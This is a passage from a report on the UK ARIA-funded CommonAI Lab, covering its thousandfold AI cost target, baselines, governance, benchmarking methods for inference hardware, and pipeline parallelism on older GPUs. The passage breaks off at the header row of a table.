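A 40 per cent improvement here means a pound buys 1.4 times as much computing. If prices instead fell by 40 per cent a year, a pound would buy 1.67 times as much each year, and a thousandfold reduction in cost would take 13.5 years.

### Why the target needs a baseline and a date

The programme is due to end in September 2027, three and a half years after the call for proposals. A team might announce then that its hardware has made AI a thousand times cheaper to run. If chips keep improving by 49 per cent a year, commercial hardware will by then offer about four times as much performance for the money as in March 2024. If better algorithms keep cutting the cost of a given ability threefold a year, they will have reduced it by a further factor of about 47. Together, these improvements would make the same ability about 190 times cheaper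 on commercial hardware.

If the team compares its hardware with the best commercial system of 2027 running the same model, the new technology has to supply the whole thousandfold gain. If the baseline is 2024 hardware, the technology has to be only about 250 times better than what customers could buy in 2027. If the baseline is the 2024 cost of reaching a given test score, a fivefold advantage over hardware on sale in 2027 would be enough.

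ARIA evidently did not mean that last comparison, because its 2024 call ruled out funding for purely algorithmic advances that work on commercial hardware, but the phrase "AI at 1/1000th the cost" still allows it. The deadline is just as important, because at the recent pace of hardware improvement, a thousandfold gain over 2024 would arrive in about 2041 without ARIA's help, if the trend lasted that long.

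### Measuring against a moving baseline

ARIA recognised from the start that its comparison would go out of date. The 2024 call provided for an evaluation team to review the models and costs every six months. In June 2024 ARIA offered up to £1 million for this work, which covered only training. The example timetable left the comparison between ARIA's technologies and commercial hardware until the final report, in month 36.

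That schedule soon looked too slow. In early 2025 Bramhavar asked the 12 teams whether to replace the cost target with a technical measure such as operations per watt. They overwhelmingly preferred cost, because technical specifications leave out much of what makes hardware useful and cost is the main factor in whether anyone adopts it. They also wanted continuous tracking of commercial hardware costs and quicker information about the models developers use.

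In February 2025, ARIA issued a new tender, offering up to £2 million for a team to choose current models, apply the best known software improvements, run the models on commercial accelerators and estimate the cost. The work now covered pre-training, fine-tuning and inference, with reports every three months from May 2025 to September 2027. An up-to-date baseline prevents startups from claiming credit for progress already available to anyone who buys commercial hardware.

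Researchers at the University of Edinburgh hold the benchmarking grant. Their *MoE-CAP* (2025) is a method for comparing systems that run mixture-of-experts models. It counts the cost of CPUs, memory and the links between chips as well as GPUs, so it fills some of the gaps in ARIA's £4.4 million example.

The evaluators are less separate from the programme than ARIA first intended. The 2024 call barred teams with research funding from also serving as evaluators, but the 2025 tender did not repeat that rule and asked applicants to declare conflicts of interest. Luo Mai, whom *MoE-CAP* lists among the researchers on the benchmarking grant, also co-leads one of the simulator projects, whose other leaders include Robert Mullins, CommonAI's chief technology officer. The conflict is limited because a simulator does not compete with the chips under test, but it gives outsiders a reason to want the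 baseline figures published. Bramhavar promised quarterly reports to researchers worldwide. The tender also called for wide sharing, but its milestones required delivery only to ARIA and the funded teams.

Updating the baseline as prices fall does not set a deadline for meeting the target, and the 2024 call allowed ARIA to adjust its targets at the end of each phase. Success or failure would be clear only if ARIA named a model, a speed of service, a commercial system with its price on a given day, and the date by which new hardware should do the same work for a thousandth of the cost.

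## How technologies are chosen, funded and installed

An organisation that wants its technology in one of the Lab's racks first fills in an expression of interest on ARIA's website. CommonAI CIC selects the partners. Each partner must make what ARIA calls a matched contribution to developing the technology, in money or technical work, while ARIA pays to integrate the technology into a rack and test it. To make a new part run with the rest of the system, engineers have to connect its power and cooling, write the software that controls it, and divide a model between it and the other chips. CommonAI then installs the rack in a data centre, where outside users can run models on it.

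ARIA has published the outline of this procedure but few of the details.

| Step | What ARIA has stated | What the Lab's page leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Expression of interest | Organisations with an idea for a future cluster can apply | Deadlines; whether applicants must be based in the UK |
| Selection | CommonAI CIC runs it | Scoring criteria; who decides; how they handle conflicts of interest |
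| Partner's contribution | Matched; technical, financial or both | The ratio; how to value equipment and staff time |
| Integration and testing | ARIA pays | The budget for each rack; when to abandon a failing one |
| Access | End users can run AI models | Who qualifies, for how long and at what price |

The Lab's purpose implies some criteria for applicants. The technology must be unproven in a complete system but mature enough to run models. The maturity requirement probably rules out much of ARIA's own research for now. None of the four companies with a cluster led any of the 12 projects that Scaling Compute chose in 2024.

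It is also unclear how the first partners were chosen. In June 2026, ARIA was already naming Callosum, Oriole Networks and Sequrity.AI as partners while inviting ideas for future racks, so these three may not have applied through the form.

ARIA (2024) described its usual process for choosing research projects. Applicants first submit a concept paper and then, if ARIA encourages them, a full proposal that covers the budget, intellectual property and possible conflicts of interest. ARIA also checks outside experts for conflicts before they help the programme director review the proposals. CommonAI may use a similar process, but applicants to the Lab cannot tell from ARIA's description.

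The matched contribution means the public does not pay the whole cost of developing a private product. It also discourages companies that have little faith in their own technology. But prototypes have no market price, so the contribution is hard to value. A startup that supplied ten circuit boards and valued them at £100,000 each would appear to have contributed £1 million, even if they cost £250,000 to make. Lumai, the partner in Cluster 4, also has a government contract, so taxpayers could pay for both halves of the match unless the Lab's rules prevent it.

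### One unproven technology per rack

Each "structured pilot" tests one new part, such as the accelerators, the memory or the links between chips, in a rack of otherwise conventional equipment. If the rack performs better or worse than expected, the new part is the most likely cause. If the chips, memory and network were all new, the results would be much harder to interpret, because any of them could be at fault, or two of them might work badly together.

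To tell whether the new part caused a difference, the Lab also needs the right comparison. ARIA plans to compare each rack with existing commercial systems, which differ from the Lab's racks in many ways at once. Suppose that tokens from an experimental rack cost 20 per cent more than tokens from a commercial one. The new technology may have failed, or it may have cut the cost by a fifth, if tokens from the same rack with only conventional parts would have cost 50 per cent more than the commercial rack's. To find out, the Lab would have to replace the new part with a conventional one and repeat the test. This is fairly simple for a network switch, but much harder for a technology that determines how the whole rack works.

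A new part also needs new software, which is usually far less polished than the programs engineers have spent years tuning for Nvidia's GPUs. A disappointing first result may therefore be due more to the software than to the hardware.

The design's bigger weakness is that it undervalues technologies that work best together. In a rack that spends half its time calculating and half moving data, a chip that calculates ten times as fast makes the whole rack only about 1.8 times as fast, and so does a network that moves data ten times as fast. Together they would make the rack ten times as fast, because each half of the work would take a tenth of the time, but multiplying their separate results gives only 3.3 times. A buyer who ignored any technology that failed to double a rack's speed on its own would reject both.

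This matters because ARIA suggested in its September 2026 article that future systems might combine different chips, memory, networks and software for particular workloads. Cluster 2 partly does this by mixing several kinds of chip, but the software that assigns work to them is unproven.

The Lab cannot test every combination. Four technologies allow 11 combinations of two or more, which would take five and a half years to test at one rack every six months. It could instead use its measurements to improve the simulators that ARIA already funds, and then build only the combinations that look best in simulation. It could also keep a successful technology as a standard part of later racks.

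### One rack every six months

In June 2026, ARIA said that the Lab would build a new rack every six months. ARIA repeated this in September and contrasted it with waiting years between demonstrations. By November, ARIA had removed the figure from the Lab's page, leaving the Lab without a current public schedule. The removal may have been routine editing, since other parts of the page changed too.

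Counting from the launch on 26 February 2026, the first rack was due in late August and the second is due in late February 2027. There is little public evidence of what the Lab has installed. The government said on 8 December that the Lab was running real workloads on British hardware. It did not identify the hardware or say how many racks there were, but the statement implies at least one working system, which would roughly fit the planned pace.

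Not all four named clusters are finished racks. In November, Photonics Online ran a headline that the Lab "deploys" Lumai's technology, but the article described a future deployment.

At the original pace, the Lab has time for only three racks before Scaling Compute ends in September 2027, one fewer than the number of clusters already announced. Kao Data says CommonAI will deploy at least five systems at its new host, although it is not clear whether a system means one rack or several. At that pace, a fifth rack would be due in August 2028. The Lab will therefore have to build racks in parallel or find funding and management that last beyond the programme.

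Building quickly helps a new rack compete with commercial hardware. If that hardware keeps improving by 49 per cent a year for the same money, a rack that takes two years to build will compete with equipment 2.2 times as good as when the project started, compared with about 1.2 times for a rack built in six months. But some faults appear only after months of use, so the Lab will need to keep its older racks running while it builds new ones.

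### Kao Data as host

Kao Data announced in October 2026 that CommonAI had chosen it to host the Lab. The most likely site is Kao Data's campus in Harlow, Essex, which is convenient for CommonAI's engineers in Cambridge. Kao Data promotes the campus for AI computing.

The Harlow campus can take racks of up to 40 kilowatts with air cooling or 100 kilowatts with liquid cooling, according to Kao Data's *AI & HPC*. These are general figures, and the company may have agreed different ones for the Lab. Kao Data (2025) designed its 17.6-megawatt building there, KLON-03, to hold both kinds of rack in the same room, with pipes carrying coolant directly to the chips in the liquid-cooled ones. The mixture would suit the Lab, whose clusters range from older GPUs to optical processors. Nvidia's 72-GPU racks draw more than 100 kilowatts, so the Lab might need a special arrangement to run one alongside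 its own racks as a commercial baseline.

Kao Data gives Harlow's power usage effectiveness as 1.2, meaning the building uses 1.2 units of electricity for every unit that reaches the computers. Most of the extra goes on cooling. At 20p per kilowatt-hour, electricity for a rack drawing 100 kilowatts all year would cost about £210,000, including this overhead. Five such racks would cost just over £1 million a year to power, a small part of the £50 million ARIA has committed to the Lab.

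The Lab would also be small by the standards of the campus. In June, Kao Data (2026) announced that Nebius, a company that rents out AI computing, would take 22 megawatts at Harlow for ten years. Five 100-kilowatt racks would need about 2 per cent of that. Nebius will use part of its capacity to run open models for customers, so if the Lab is at Harlow, it will share the campus with the kind of business that the Lab's partners hope to supply.

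### What a data centre tests

When a new device is tested on a laboratory bench, its inventors can usually adjust it when it malfunctions and stop the experiment once they have a good result. In a data centre, the device has to fit a standard cabinet, stay within a fixed power limit and get rid of its heat while other hot machines run nearby. Technicians who did not design it must be able to repair it. Fan vibration and temperature changes could be a particular problem for optical equipment, which often depends on precise alignment. IT Brief UK reported that the Lab would test cost, efficiency and reliability under conditions like these.

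Reliability is especially hard to judge from a small demonstration. If a new component fails once every five years on average, a bench device with five of them would fail about once a year, and a three-month demonstration would probably finish without a failure. A rack with 500 of them would have about 100 failures a year, or two a week. If each failure stopped the whole rack for a day, the rack would be down for more than a quarter of the year, which would raise the cost per token.

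Kao Data guarantees its customers 100 per cent uptime. Such guarantees normally cover the building's power and cooling, not the computers inside, so they would not protect the Lab from a faulty chip. They make it easier to find out why a rack has stopped, because the building is less likely to be at fault. Even a long, successful run in Harlow could not show whether a factory can make the new part by the thousand, or at what price.

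### Who answers for the money

Parliament created ARIA through the Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022. The Act lets the agency give particular weight to research that could bring large benefits but carries a high risk of failure. Ministers fund ARIA and can direct it on national security grounds, but they do not choose its projects. The head of the National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog, audits ARIA's accounts, which go to Parliament with its annual report.

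For the Lab, tolerance of failure should mean that a rack can perform worse than a commercial system without counting as wasted money, provided that other people learn why. It should not excuse a rack that arrives a year late because of poor planning. Outsiders will be able to tell these failures apart only if the Lab publishes bad results as well as good ones, and a startup looking for investors has a reason to keep a bad result quiet. Ferris promised "open benchmarks" when CommonAI announced the Lab, but he did not say whether a partner could stop the Lab from publishing a result.

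The Freedom of Information Act 2000 gives people a right to ask for records that public bodies hold, but it does not cover ARIA or private companies such as CommonAI CIC, so the public cannot use it to get the results. Opposition MPs and transparency campaigners objected to ARIA's exemption when Parliament debated the agency in 2021. They pointed out that DARPA, the American defence research agency that inspired ARIA, has to answer such requests under US law. Ministers replied that requests would burden a small agency that needed to move quickly, and that its published reports and accounts would keep it accountable.

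That reply is less convincing for the Lab than for ARIA's more speculative research, because the Lab's comparisons are useful only if buyers can trust them. Startups have trade secrets to protect, but freedom of information law already allows public bodies to withhold those. The law also covers the government department helping to fund the Lab, so people can ask for the department's records, although it may refuse if releasing them would harm a company's commercial interests.

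ARIA is also exempt from the procurement rules that require most public bodies to advertise large contracts and let suppliers compete for them, which helps it buy unusual equipment quickly. The exemption probably made little difference to the choice of CommonAI, because CommonAI received a grant, and procurement rules do not normally cover grants. Outsiders could still judge the choice better if ARIA described the other organisations it considered.

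Unlike an ordinary company, CommonAI CIC is a community interest company and must publish a yearly report on how it has benefited the community. A rule called the asset lock also stops it from transferring assets for less than they are worth, unless the transfer benefits the community or goes to another body with a similar lock. A regulator can investigate community interest companies and, in serious cases, remove their directors, but its supervision is generally light.

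These duties only partly address the concern about CommonAI's commercial ties. A startup might reasonably worry about applying to the Lab if one of Anthemis's planned venture funds had invested in a rival. CommonAI says the CIC is not-for-profit and "unconflicted". When CommonAI announced the Lab, Bramhavar described it as a "rigorous, independent platform".

The asset lock supports that answer on money, because the CIC cannot simply hand its grant to investors. But a place in the Lab could make a startup more valuable, and the asset lock does not stop a director from favouring a company part-owned by an affiliated fund. Directors must declare such interests to their board, but not to rival applicants. CommonAI could remove much of the concern by publishing its selection criteria and a register of interests, and using outside reviewers, as ARIA does.

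The Lab is also about to change leaders, as Bramhavar's term nears its end. By November 2026, ARIA had closed applications for a new programme director in the same research area but was still accepting them for Lab director. The new Lab director will have to settle the Lab's governance after ARIA has committed £50 million and four companies have secured clusters. Clear rules on selection and conflicts of interest would do the most good if the new director published them before CommonAI chooses a fifth partner.

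## How to compare an experimental rack with a commercial one

The Lab needs to give its own rack and the commercial one the same test, because a rack's score depends on the model, the prompts and the software as well as the hardware. SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Benchmark for LLM Inference* sets out rules for comparing commercial systems, and most of them would suit the Lab too. A fair comparison has seven steps:

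1. Fix the model, its numerical precision and the quality of its answers. Storing each weight in half a byte instead of one byte halves the data that a chip reads for it, which can nearly double the speed of decode but may make the answers worse. Both racks should run the same version of the model and pass the same accuracy test.
2. Fix the workload: the length of the prompts and answers, the pauses between requests, and the amount of text that successive requests share. Fill the KV cache before the measurements start, since a server that has just started up has nothing stored to reuse.
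3. Tune the software on both racks, with similar effort and up to the same date.
4. Measure throughput at several levels of interactivity, from a few users to as many as the rack can serve. Record how long users wait for their first token as well.
5. Measure power where the electricity enters the rack, so that the figure includes processors, switches, fans and any lasers. Then add the building's cooling.
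6. Work out the total cost of ownership and divide it by the tokens served, using prices from the same date for both racks.
7. Publish the settings, software versions and logs, including those of failed runs.

The accuracy test in step 1 can catch serious faults that a speed test misses. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) describes a fault in SGLang, a widely used open program for serving models, that put cached data in the wrong places. The faulty version would have scored well on a speed test, but in a test with 127,500 tokens of shared text, the model retrieved only 2 of 128 planted facts. After engineers fixed the fault, it retrieved all 128.

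Waiting times matter because engineers can often raise throughput by accepting longer waits. Another change to SGLang raised output throughput by 141 per cent in a test with coding agents, but the median wait for the first token rose from 36.5 to 59 seconds.

### Why the result is a curve

Larger batches raise a rack's throughput but slow each user's answer, so every rack has a range of possible results. Plotting a rack's best throughput at each level of interactivity (how fast each user's answer arrives) gives a curve, and the curves of two racks can cross.

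Suppose that a commercial rack and an experimental rack each cost £105 an hour to own and run. The throughput figures below are invented.

| Tokens per second for each user | Commercial rack: total tokens per second | Commercial rack: cost per million | Experimental rack: total tokens per second | Experimental rack: cost per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 100,000 | £0.29 | 60,000 | £0.49 |
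| 50 | 80,000 | £0.36 | 55,000 | £0.53 |
| 100 | 50,000 | £0.58 | 45,000 | £0.65 |
| 200 | 10,000 | £2.92 | 30,000 | £0.97 |

A company that summarises documents overnight needs no more than 25 tokens a second, and at that speed the commercial rack is 40 per cent cheaper. If a company's customers expect 200 tokens a second, the experimental rack costs a third as much as the commercial one. Either supplier could truthfully advertise a large advantage by quoting only the row that favours it.

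In real systems, too, which one is cheaper can depend on the speed each user gets. SemiAnalysis compared Nvidia's GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs, with AMD's MI355X GPU on GLM 5.3, a Chinese model with 744 billion weights. At 130 tokens a second per user, a million tokens cost 3.7 cents on the Nvidia system and 4.3 cents on AMD's. At 224 tokens a second, they cost 11.5 cents on Nvidia's and 9.6 cents on AMD's.

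These costs are so low because they evidently include input tokens, most of which the servers read from the cache. The Nvidia system was running about 48 sessions at 130 tokens a second each, or about 6,200 output tokens a second in total, yet SemiAnalysis credits each chip with over 17,000. A comparison can therefore be badly wrong if it counts all tokens for one system and only output tokens for the other. SemiAnalysis also warns that when a system uses separate chips for prefill and decode, the cost figure covers only one of the two groups, so gaps as small as these might disappear if both were counted.

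A single score that combines speed with waiting time is convenient but hides the trade-off between them. SemiAnalysis' *GLM 5.3 on AgentX* describes an experimental score that divides the number of output tokens by the total time the user waits. If a 444-token answer starts after five seconds and then arrives at 100 tokens a second, the score is 47. Penalizing the initial delay this way is fair for a chatbot, but the delay matters less for an agent working unattended. SemiAnalysis advises buyers to check the separate curves for speed and waiting time before relying on such a score.

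### The public benchmarks

Three organisations publish the main comparisons of inference hardware. MLCommons, an industry body, runs MLPerf Inference. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, runs InferenceX, which includes AgentX, a test with coding agents. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models and hardware, runs AA-AgentPerf, which it introduced in *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026).

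| Benchmark | Workload | Main result | Could a prototype enter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLPerf Inference | Set models and data, with and without limits on waiting time | Requests or tokens per second | Yes, in a category for research and development systems |
| InferenceX | Requests of fixed length; recorded coding sessions (AgentX) | Curves of throughput, cost and power against interactivity | Yes; anyone can run the software, but SemiAnalysis decides what it publishes |
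| AA-AgentPerf | Recorded coding sessions | Agents served per megawatt at a set speed | Probably; submissions are open, but the models are large |

MLPerf has the most formal process. insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases MLPerf Inference v5.1 Benchmark Results* (2025) describes the suite as open-source, peer-reviewed and neutral between chip designs. Companies run the tests on their own systems and submit the results for review. The tests show how much throughput falls when waiting time is limited. Four GB300 NVL72 racks running DeepSeek-R1 produced 2.49 million tokens a second when all the requests were available at the start, according to StorageReview's *NVIDIA Sets MLPerf Inference v6.0 Records with Blackwell Ultra Platform*. Throughput was 38 per cent lower when requests arrived over time, as in a live service.

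MLPerf would be a demanding but useful check on one of the Lab's racks. However, it reports a few points rather than a full curve, gives no cost per token and makes power measurements optional. Entrants also choose which tests to run. The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* found the April 2026 results only partly comparable, because Nvidia, AMD and Intel used different models, scenarios and system configurations. The industry also helps write the tests, and MLCommons' *Congratulations to MLPerf Inference v6.0* credits employees of Nvidia, Dell and AMD with creating new ones. MLCommons is now developing MLPerf Endpoints, which should come closer to measuring a complete service.

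InferenceX is closer to what the Lab needs, because SemiAnalysis tests each system under many loads and publishes the commands and logs behind every data point. For AgentX, the firm recorded 393 coding sessions, most of them long. The median request had 142,016 input tokens and 444 output tokens. To protect privacy, SemiAnalysis replaces the text with synthetic tokens but preserves the length and timing of requests and which passages they share. Each simulated agent waits for an answer before sending any request that depends on it, so a faster server gets through more of the session in the same time.

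Synthetic text makes tests of speculative decoding less realistic, because a small model usually predicts meaningless text less accurately than real code. SemiAnalysis therefore measures the share of predictions that the large model accepts on real coding tasks and applies that rate in the test. AgentX cannot measure whether a model's code works, so it needs a separate accuracy test.

A startup can run AgentX on its own server if the server accepts requests in OpenAI's format and has enough memory for long sessions. For servers with less memory, SemiAnalysis offers a version without requests longer than 256,000 tokens. SemiAnalysis calls InferenceX independent and vendor-neutral, but it lists Nvidia, AMD and OpenAI among its supporters. Nvidia also maintains the program that generates the test traffic, though the code is open for others to check.

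For AA-AgentPerf, Artificial Analysis sets a minimum speed and a maximum wait based on the service users want, then adds simulated agents until the system misses either target. The speed targets for the model DeepSeek V4 Pro were 20, 60 and 180 tokens a second. At 20 tokens a second, 95 per cent of requests had to receive their first token within 10 seconds. The company keeps most of its test sessions private so that suppliers cannot tune their systems to them.

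The first results from Artificial Analysis's benchmark had two weaknesses that the Lab should avoid. Nvidia supplied tuned settings for its B300 and GB300 systems, while Artificial Analysis prepared the settings for AMD's MI355X itself and warned that AMD's system might have more room to improve. The power figures also covered only the GPUs and their memory, leaving out CPUs, networking and cooling. A small startup would also struggle to run the test model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, because its roughly 1.6 trillion weights take up some 800 gigabytes even at half a byte each. Artificial Analysis planned to add a model with about 120 billion weights, which would be more practical for a prototype.

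### A recent test of a prototype chip

OpenAI's benchmarking of Jalapeño, its first inference chip, is a good example of how to compare a prototype with commercial hardware. *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (August 2026) reported InferenceX results for three models. The figures below are for DeepSeek-R1, with prompts of about 8,000 tokens and answers of about 1,000. Both systems ran at the same precision and without speculative decoding.

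| Measure | Jalapeño | Nvidia GB300 |
|---|---|---|
| Rated power of one chip | 700 W | 1,400 W |
| Highest throughput per kilowatt (input and output tokens per second) | 19,641 | 11,781 |
| Highest throughput per chip, calculated from the two rows above | 13,700 | 16,500 |
| Fastest speed for one user (tokens per second) | 700 | 169 |
| Throughput per kilowatt at 169 tokens per second for each user | 12,258 | 118 |

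OpenAI could have reported Jalapeño's throughput per kilowatt as 1.7 times or 104 times that of the GB300. The larger number comes from the far end of Nvidia's curve, where the GB300 reaches 169 tokens a second only by serving very few users. Jalapeño can still serve many at that speed. Per chip, the GB300's peak throughput is about 20 per cent higher than Jalapeño's. On these figures, a buyer with limited electricity would prefer Jalapeño, but comparing the two on cost would also require the price of each chip.

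OpenAI divided throughput by the chips' rated power, which leaves out the rest of the rack. *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026) used an estimate of the total power drawn from the grid instead. Jalapeño still came out ahead of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the GB300, even though the Blackwell systems used speculative decoding and Jalapeño did not. Jalapeño also matched Nvidia's chips on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems. That result rules out gross errors but is a weak check on long or difficult work.

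The evidence is stronger than a company's word but weaker than an independent test. OpenAI supplied all the numbers, and SemiAnalysis staff watched the runs in OpenAI's laboratory. The chips were engineering samples, and the tests did not include AgentX. Shan and colleagues also considered Blackwell an incomplete baseline, because Nvidia was starting to ship its successor, Vera Rubin, which uses the same new generation of memory as Jalapeño. Jalapeño produced more tokens per megawatt than Vera Rubin did in its July results, but about the same number per dollar.

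The Lab could copy much of this approach by running a public benchmark on a startup's hardware before production, with outside engineers present. By November, SemiAnalysis had listed Jalapeño among the chips in its comparison of agent workloads, which suggests that a prototype can move on to a harder test within months.

### When only one part gets cheaper

Making one part cheaper has the same limited effect on a rack's cost as making one part faster has on its speed. If a component accounts for a share *s* of the total cost and becomes *n* times cheaper, the rest of the cost, 1 − *s*, stays the same. The component's own share shrinks to *s* ÷ *n*. This gives:

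new total ÷ old total = 1 − *s* + *s* ÷ *n*

If a network makes up 30 per cent of a rack's cost and becomes 100 times cheaper, the rack's new cost is 1 − 0.3 + 0.3 ÷ 100, or 0.703 of the old one. That saves only about 30 per cent, and even a free network would save hardly any more. One component can make a rack ten times cheaper only if it accounts for at least 90 per cent of the cost, or a thousand times cheaper only if it accounts for at least 99.9 per cent.

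The formula assumes that the rack still serves the same number of tokens. If the new component multiplies throughput by *k*, the cost per token is the new total divided by *k*. Suppose the network becomes twice as expensive instead of 100 times cheaper, but doubles the rack's throughput. The rack then costs 1.3 times as much, so each token costs 1.3/2 = 0.65 times as much as before, which is a larger saving than the 100-times-cheaper network delivers.

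### How a comparison goes wrong

Most unfair comparisons leave some trace in the published figures.

| Fault | What it does | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated baseline | Credits the new hardware with progress that anyone can buy | The commercial system is a generation old, or its results are |
| Untuned software on one side | Makes good hardware look slow | That side scores well below public results for the same hardware and model |
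| Lower precision on one side | Raises speed, perhaps at the expense of accuracy | The results omit the number format or the accuracy scores |
| Unrealistic prompts | Favours hardware that suits one kind of request | Every prompt has the same length, or the ranking changes with recorded sessions |
| Omitted cooling or host processors | Hides part of the power and cost | The power figure equals the number of accelerators times their rated power |
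| Prototype prices against volume prices | Distorts the cost in either direction | One price is a quotation and the other is a forecast or a manufacturing cost |

A comparison should account for software, which can reverse a ranking even when the hardware stays the same. Quilici and colleagues found that on DeepSeek V4 Pro, AMD's MI355X matched Nvidia's B200 on performance per dollar until 21 August 2026, with each chip running a different serving program. Improvements to the B200's program then put Nvidia ahead. Nvidia's *MLPerf Benchmarks* reports that software alone raised the GB300 NVL72's throughput by up to 2.7 times between two rounds of tests. If the Lab found that a new chip was twice as fast as a commercial rack running six-month-old software, the chip might have no advantage over the same rack running current software.

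Choosing the prompts is harder, because realistic workloads differ so much. The average request on OpenRouter has about 6,000 input tokens, compared with about 27,000 in AA-AgentPerf. AgentX's median is 142,016, but its sessions came from SemiAnalysis' own staff, who may not be typical programmers. The Lab could run short chats, long documents and coding sessions separately, and publish its choice of prompts before it sees the results.

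Comparing only the accelerators can greatly exaggerate a saving in power. Suppose the accelerators in a commercial rack use 60 of its 100 kilowatts, and new ones do the same work with 6. The new accelerators are ten times as efficient, but the whole rack still draws 46 kilowatts, so it is about 2.2 times as efficient. If the new accelerators need another 20 kilowatts of supporting equipment, the rack is only about 1.5 times as efficient.

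The Lab could publish both what it paid for each experimental rack and what the supplier expects to charge at a stated production volume. Publishing only the prototype's price would be unfair to a startup that builds its parts by hand, but relying only on the forecast would let the startup assume that its factory will work as planned. Prices also depend on profit margins. Shan and colleagues attribute part of Jalapeño's cost advantage to the lower margins of Broadcom, OpenAI's chip partner, compared with Nvidia's.

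### What the Lab has published

The Lab has announced the purpose of its comparisons but not yet its method. In November 2026, ARIA's page for the Lab did not specify the models, the commercial systems, the levels of interactivity or the rules for calculating cost. In February, Ferris promised open benchmarks, which could mean open test software, open results or both.

ARIA has been more specific about the separate benchmarking work it funds. Its 2025 tender required the team to publish its reports under a licence that lets anyone reuse them, and its software under two common open-source licences. ARIA also said it would judge proposals on how fully they covered costs, including links between chips, cooling and energy.

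The ARIA-funded TEAS Bench may be the best starting point for the Lab, because it covers Tenstorrent and Cerebras chips as well as Nvidia's and AMD's, and estimates the cost of both renting and buying hardware. Teams at the University of Edinburgh and Imperial College London released it in September 2026, though the announcement from EPCC, the Edinburgh computing centre involved, does not mention the Lab. EPCC says the cheapest chip is rarely the fastest. TEAS Bench still needs work before it could separate two systems with similar results. The researchers plan to add measured energy use, run more samples of each configuration and encourage other groups to reproduce their results.

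In June, ARIA gave Sequrity.AI the job of tuning the first clusters and helping to compare them with commercial systems, which raises a question about independence. The two tasks need similar skills, but a company that has tuned an experimental rack has an interest in seeing it do well, and could unintentionally tune the commercial rack less well. The Lab could reduce this risk by using the commercial supplier's published settings or by inviting the supplier to tune its own rack. By November, Sequrity.AI no longer appeared on the Lab's page, and no replacement was listed there.

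None of the four clusters had public results by early December 2026. ARIA's September article described what Clusters 1 to 3 were testing but gave no measurements, and the Lab's page in November listed none for any cluster.

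## Clusters 1 and 2: older GPUs in a pipeline, and different chips sharing the work

The Lab's first two clusters depend more on new ways of dividing up a model's work than on new chips. Cluster 1 spreads one model across GPUs that are cheap because they are old or lack fast connections. Cluster 2 gives each part of a job to the kind of chip that does it best.

ARIA describes Cluster 1 as a test of whether pipeline parallelism can get useful inference performance from older GPUs and commodity GPUs, the kind used in ordinary servers and gaming computers. The Lab's partner in this cluster is Quettaflop AI, though ARIA's September article did not name the company, the GPUs or the network that connects them.

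### Two ways to split a model

A model with 70 billion one-byte weights needs 70 gigabytes of memory, and an older GPU may have only 16 or 24. The operator therefore has to split the model between several GPUs.

Tensor parallelism splits every layer across several GPUs. Each GPU holds a slice of the layer's weights and does part of the calculation, and the GPUs must combine their partial results before any of them can start the next layer. In Erdil's 80-layer example, this means 320 exchanges for every token. Nvidia's large racks have special links that make each exchange very quick. On an ordinary network, where an exchange might take 50 microseconds to start, the startup delays alone would add 16 milliseconds to every token. According to *SiPipe* (2025), this communication becomes a bottleneck at between four and eight GPUs, and *FlexPipe* (2025) describes tensor parallelism as impractical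 across ordinary data-centre networks.

Pipeline parallelism gives each GPU a set of consecutive whole layers. If eight GPUs share an 80-layer model, the first holds layers 1 to 10, the next layers 11 to 20, and so on. Each GPU sends the next one only the hidden state, the list of numbers that represents a token at that point in the model. In Llama 3 70B, the list has 8,192 numbers. At two bytes each, that is about 16 kilobytes per token at each of the seven boundaries between GPUs.

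A 10-gigabit network, modest for a data centre, can carry 16 kilobytes in about 13 microseconds. Tokens for 64 users come to about a megabyte and take less than a millisecond. *Characterizing Parallelism Strategies in LLM Inference* (2026) notes that the time to start a transfer matters more than bandwidth when messages are this small. But each token needs only seven transfers, which add about a third of a millisecond at 50 microseconds each. Prefill moves much more data, about 130 megabytes per boundary for an 8,000-token prompt, which takes a tenth of a second on the same network. The software can send this in pieces while the GPU works on the next part of the prompt.

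### Keeping the pipeline full

A pipeline wastes time when it fills and empties. Suppose an operator divides a job into *m* small batches and sends them through *p* GPUs. The last GPU has nothing to do until the first batch has passed through the *p* − 1 GPUs before it, and the first GPU has nothing to do once it has finished the last batch. The whole job takes *m* + *p* − 1 intervals, and each GPU works for *m* of them, so:

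idle fraction = (*p* − 1) ÷ (*m* + *p* − 1)

With eight GPUs and eight batches, the GPUs are idle for 7/15 of the time, or 47 per cent. With 64 batches, this falls to 7/71, or about 10 per cent. Prefill can get close to the lower figure because the pieces of a long prompt can follow one another through the pipeline.

Decode is harder because a user's next token depends on the previous one, which has to pass through all eight GPUs first. With only one user, seven of the eight GPUs are idle at any moment. To keep them all busy, the operator needs at least eight groups of users, each at a different point in the pipeline. When a group's tokens leave the last GPU, the group returns to the first GPU to start its next tokens. The pipeline stays full as long as every group takes about the same time.

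Adding users raises the total number of tokens but does not speed up anyone's answer, because each token still has to go through every layer in turn, and only one GPU works on it at a time. With tensor parallelism, all eight GPUs read their share of the weights at once, so a single user's answer gets faster if the links are good enough.

Dividing users into groups also makes each GPU read its weights more often. Prime Intellect, a company that runs models on computers scattered across the internet, points out that small batches keep a pipeline busy in training but help little in inference, because memory bandwidth limits decode and a GPU takes roughly as long to process two sequences as one. If an operator splits 64 users into eight groups of eight, each GPU has to read its weights eight times to produce one token for every user, instead of once with a single batch of 64.

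### Cheap to buy, expensive to run

Suppose eight older GPUs run the 70-billion-weight model in a pipeline for users with 8,000-token conversations. Each GPU has 16 gigabytes of memory, a memory bandwidth of 900 gigabytes a second and a rated power of 300 watts, matching one version of Nvidia's V100, which came out in 2017. Each holds 8.75 gigabytes of weights, which leaves room for the KV caches of eight groups of five users.

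The table compares this pipeline with one H100 and with two H100s that use tensor parallelism. It assumes ideal speeds and that electricity costs 20p per kilowatt-hour, and it leaves out prefill, network delays and the servers that hold the GPUs. The H100 is slightly slower here than in the earlier example because the table uses its exact bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes a second, which the earlier example rounded up.

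| System | Users at once | Tokens per second for each user | Total tokens per second | Rated power | Electricity per million tokens |
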